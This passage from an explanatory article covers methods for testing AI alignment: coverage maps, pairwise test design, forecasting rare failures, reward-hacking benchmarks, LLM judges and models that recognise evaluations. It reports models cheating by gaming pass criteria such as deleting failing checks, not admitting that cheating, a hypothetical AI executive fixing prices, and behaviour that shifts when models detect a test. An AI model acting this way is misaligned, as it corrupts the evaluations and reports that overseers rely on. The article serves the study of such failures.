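where B is the variance between wordings and W is the variance between runs of one wording. More repeats shrink only the second term. If the true rate is 10% and half of the variance comes from the wording, 100 wordings with one run each give a standard error of 3 percentage points. Ten wordings with ten runs each cost the same and give 7 points.

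### Hollander's coverage map

In 2026 Yoav Hollander, a founder and the chief technology officer of Foretellix, proposed on the company's blog that AI developers borrow coverage maps from vehicle testing for alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developers intend. Foretellix sells verification for vehicles that uses such maps.

He starts from a report by the AI company Anthropic, *Teaching Claude Why*. Anthropic found that showing its model Claude examples of good behaviour barely helped, while training it on documents about its principles and on fictional stories cut misaligned behaviour to less than a third. Anthropic also said that it could not list every possible scenario. Hollander suggests using a map to decide which stories to write and where to test:

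1. List the dimensions that might matter. His examples are the type of temptation, what the model knows, complicating factors, its role, the severity, and the principle at stake.
2. Cross two dimensions at a time. Each pair of values, such as "profit" and "AI chief executive", forms a bucket. Choose the values of all the other dimensions at random.
3. Write a few training stories for each bucket, train the model on them, and measure how often it fails in each bucket.
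4. Train more on the areas where it fails, and test again.
5. Train the model on long tasks by trial and error (reinforcement learning), then test every bucket again, because this training may undo the earlier gains.

He illustrates the result with three buckets:

| Role and temptation | Failure rate | Tests run, as a share of those planned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI researcher tempted by reputation | 5.2% | 95% |
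| AI assistant tempted by self-preservation | 1.1% | 100% |
| AI chief executive tempted by profit | 0.5% | 23% |

If the 0.5% came from one failure in 200 runs, the true rate could be over 2%, so the chief executive might do worse than the assistant.

Testers revise the map as they find failures. Suppose the AI chief executive secretly agrees on prices with a competitor in one or two runs. Hollander would first run many variations of those cases to see whether they are flukes or part of a larger failure region. If the map already has a bucket for that region, the model needs more training there. If nobody had thought of price-fixing, the specification has a gap, so the map needs a new bucket and the tests a new check. Testers might also split "profit" into short-term and long-term, cross more than two dimensions where they interact, or add a dimension such as coordination between agents.

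A reader of the post objected that the proposal is largely unnecessary if developers rely on a model having good character, since more experience does not make a human chief executive more ethical. Hollander, of Foretellix, replied that testing is meant to find where the character training worked and where it didn't. That answer is convincing for evaluation, but it is less clear that adding stories bucket by bucket would improve the training, and the proposal contains no experiment. In the version on his Effective Altruism Forum page, Hollander calls the proposal "a methodology import argument, not a result."

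He also acknowledges that the method is limited because nobody knows the right dimensions in advance. He considers this the hardest problem for an agent that runs a business, because each kind of business and each strategy has its own dimensions. One option is to build a separate map for each kind of business, but he thinks that might be too much work. Other options are to organise the map by types of harm or to test a random sample of businesses. In an August 2026 follow-up, Foretellix suggests recording whatever nobody has checked as remaining risk, so that it stays in the report.

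Long tasks are also hard to test. A cut-in is over in a few seconds, but an agent might run a company for months, and each decision affects which situation comes next. The tester has to simulate competitors, regulators and a board believably, and compress months into minutes. Short tests are weak evidence of how an agent will do on such tasks, even if its failure rate per decision is low. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing at each decision, independently of the others, it has a 37% chance of making 1,000 decisions without a failure.

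The method helps least against an adversary, because failure rates lose their meaning when someone deliberately looks for the worst case. Zou (2025), in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, describes a public competition in which people attacked 50 AI agents and caused about one policy violation in every 25 chats. If each attempt succeeded independently at that rate, an attacker would have a 98% chance of at least one success in 100 chats. Zou says that fixed benchmarks with preset attacks create a false sense of security. Hollander adds that the adversary could be the model itself, if it is already misaligned and capable enough to see that a scenario is artificial.

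### The cost of six dimensions

Hollander's six dimensions, with five values each, give 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. There are 15 pairs of dimensions and 25 combinations of values for each pair, so a map of all the pairs has 375 buckets. Each test falls into 15 buckets, one for each pair of dimensions, so 25 well-chosen tests can cover all 375.

Because the agent's behaviour varies between runs, one pass per row is weak evidence of reliability. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1% takes 299 passes with no failures.

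| Plan | Runs | What it shows if every run passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 pairwise rows, once each | 25 | Little, since a row that fails half the time has a 50% chance of passing |
| 25 pairwise rows, 299 runs each | 7,475 | Each of these 25 rows fails less than 1% of the time |
| 299 different pairwise arrays, once each | 7,475 | Each of the 375 buckets fails less than 1% of the time on average |
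| Every cell once | 15,625 | The average failure rate over all cells is below 0.02% |
| Every cell, 299 runs each | 4,671,875 | Each cell fails less than 1% of the time |

If each run cost $1, testing every cell 299 times would cost $4.7 million, while either of the 7,475-run plans would cost about $7,500.

Those two plans use the same number of runs but can find different failures. The tester can create a new array from an old one by swapping values within a column, for example by exchanging "profit" and "reputation" throughout. If the swaps are random, 299 arrays cover about 5,900 different cells, while the fixed rows cover only 25. Suppose the agent always cheats under one particular combination of three values. The 25 fixed rows have a 20% chance of including that combination, while the changing arrays would include it about 60 times. If the agent cheats only under a particular combination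 of all six values, the chance of including it is 0.16% for the fixed rows and 38% for the changing arrays.

Each bound in the table applies to a single row, bucket or cell. For all 375 bucket bounds to hold at once with 95% confidence, each bucket needs 888 passes, which takes 22,200 runs in total. Refining the map increases that total. For example, a seventh dimension with five values would add 150 buckets, and 25 rows would no longer cover every pair.

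### Forecasting rare failures

A company may test a model on a few thousand prompts and then receive millions from users, so passing every test doesn't rule out failures in use. The tester may still learn something from how close the model came to failing.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the probability that a prompt produces a given bad output. This probability works like a safety margin, because a prompt that leads to the output once in a thousand runs is closer to failure than one that does so once in a billion. For a specific text, the tester can calculate the probability without a billion runs by multiplying the probabilities the model gives for each word.

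The method looks at the worst prompts in a sample and how their probabilities grow as the sample gets larger. If p is the highest probability among n prompts, statistical theory about extreme values suggests that −ln p often falls by about the same factor each time n grows tenfold. The tester measures that factor on a small sample and extends the trend. In an invented example, the factor is 0.75:

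| Prompts | Highest probability of the bad output for any prompt |
| --- | --- |
| 100 (tested) | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 (tested) | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1 million (forecast) | 1 in 340 |

A tester who ran each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly see no failures. But according to the forecast, a million users' requests will include a prompt that produces the bad output fairly easily.

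Jones and colleagues applied this to behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and taking power-seeking actions. They could forecast when such behaviours would appear across up to roughly 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested.

This is much better than treating every pass as equal, but the forecast assumes that the tested prompts come from the same mix as the real ones and that the trend continues. A new kind of request could break the trend, much as the sensor handover breaks the cut-in car's smooth margins. The method is also harder to apply to agents, because thousands of different action sequences can amount to the same misbehaviour. The tester then has to estimate the probability by repeating runs, and detecting a one-in-a-million chance would take too many runs to be practical.

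### A suite of 25 scenarios

The security company Gray Swan (2026) launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public set of safety tests, on 1 December. It has 17 benchmarks, 12 developed with the chipmaker Nvidia. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a weakness in the pass criterion instead of doing the task, for example by deleting a failing check.

That benchmark has 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 were both at 4.1%, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. At the high end, Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

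Differences this large are useful for comparing models on the same cases, but an average doesn't show where the failures are. If all 25 scenarios count equally, a rate of 4.1% could mean that a model cheats occasionally in every scenario, or that it cheats every time in one and almost never in the other 24. A developer would respond very differently to these two results, so the rates per scenario matter more than the average.

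Repeated runs also can't make up for a small number of scenarios. If a model never cheated in 25 scenarios drawn at random from a larger collection, it could still cheat every time in up to 11% of that collection (at 95% confidence). This bound doesn't hold if someone chose the scenarios by hand.

IT Brew reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cheats 11% of the time on CheatBench, the Center for AI Safety's benchmark, more than twice its rate on Gray Swan's tracker. That is still the lowest rate on the benchmark, where Muse Spark 1.3 cheats 39% of the time, Gemini 75% and Grok 78%. The two suites agree on which families of models cheat a lot, but a model's measured rate also depends on the suite.

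The rates also don't measure how often agents cheat in real use, because the scenarios give the model an opportunity to cheat and ordinary tasks may not. That frequency is the rate multiplied by how often such opportunities occur. Gray Swan, as quoted by TechRadar, says agents meet them "many times a day in ordinary work". If an agent met 20 opportunities a day and cheated in 0.8% of them, it would cheat about once every six days, and a company with 1,000 such agents would have 160 cases a day. The figure of 20 is an assumption, and without a measured one the tracker can't show how often a particular user's agent will cheat.

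A low cheating rate is also weak evidence about other risks. The tracker separately measures prompt injection, in which text that the agent reads contains malicious instructions. Fakti.bg lists success rates for these attacks from 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

### Language models as judges

A collision is easy to detect, but deciding whether an agent cheated can require reading hundreds of actions. Testers often give this job to another language model, which makes the oracle unreliable.

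The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an automated judge to detect cheating on cybersecurity tasks. AISI ran five leading models 475 times each, and all five cheated, as Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports. When asked, the models named their cheating and called it wrong less than half the time, so asking them could not replace the judge. AISI improved the judge several times and checked it against cases that people had identified by hand. The judge can still miss cheating, so AISI treats the cheating rates as lower bounds.

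Cases the judge misses weaken the zero-failure bound. If the judge catches only half the cheating, 299 passes show a cheating rate below 2% instead of 1%. False alarms matter more when cheating is rare. Suppose a model cheats in 0.8% of runs, and the judge catches every case but also flags 0.5% of honest runs. Then 38% of the flagged runs are false alarms. People would have to check the flagged runs to rank models that differ by a few tenths of a percentage point.

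### When a model recognises the test

A language model can tell from the text that a situation is artificial. Using the test table to predict how the model will act in real use then requires the additional assumption that it would have acted the same way outside the test. A car, by contrast, doesn't drive differently because it is on a test track unless someone has programmed it to.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs in a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. A model that considers this may not act on it, but testers can no longer assume that its behavior is unaffected.

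If an agent never cheated when it recognised a test, and it recognised 90% of them, only about 300 of 3,000 passed tests would contain any information about how it behaves in real use. The upper bound on its failure rate would rise from 0.1% to 1%. An agent that recognised every test would get the same results whether it was dangerous or safe, however many rows the table had.

Recognition can also make a model look worse than it is. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six OpenAI models in a test called "Respecting warnings" with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the results of the November study:

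| | In the test | In real use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs in which the model's written reasoning mentioned being tested | 57.0–83.7% | 4.6–23.5% |
| Success at respecting warnings | lower for all six models | 10.2–37.4 percentage points higher |

The model's success rate depended heavily on its guess about the test's purpose. It succeeded 61.3% of the time when it correctly guessed that it should respect warnings, but only 22.8% when it guessed that it should resist malicious instructions and so presumably distrusted the warnings. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match tests and real cases only approximately, but their result means a tester can't correct for a model's recognition of a test by assuming that its real behaviour is worse.

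Testers can measure how recognisable their tests are by mixing test runs with records of real use and asking models to tell them apart. If the models do no better than guessing, the test runs probably contain few obvious clues. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) examined this for four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and found that they could not reliably distinguish simulated runs of work at an AI company from real ones.

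That reassurance doesn't last, because newer models notice more signs that they are being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) therefore combines fixed tests for known risks with monitoring during training and use, and with audits that search for new failures. According to Infobae, the company warns that a setting that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. A fixed table can thus lose its value for a new model even if nobody has tuned the model to it, so testers have to check again with every version whether the model recognizes the tests.
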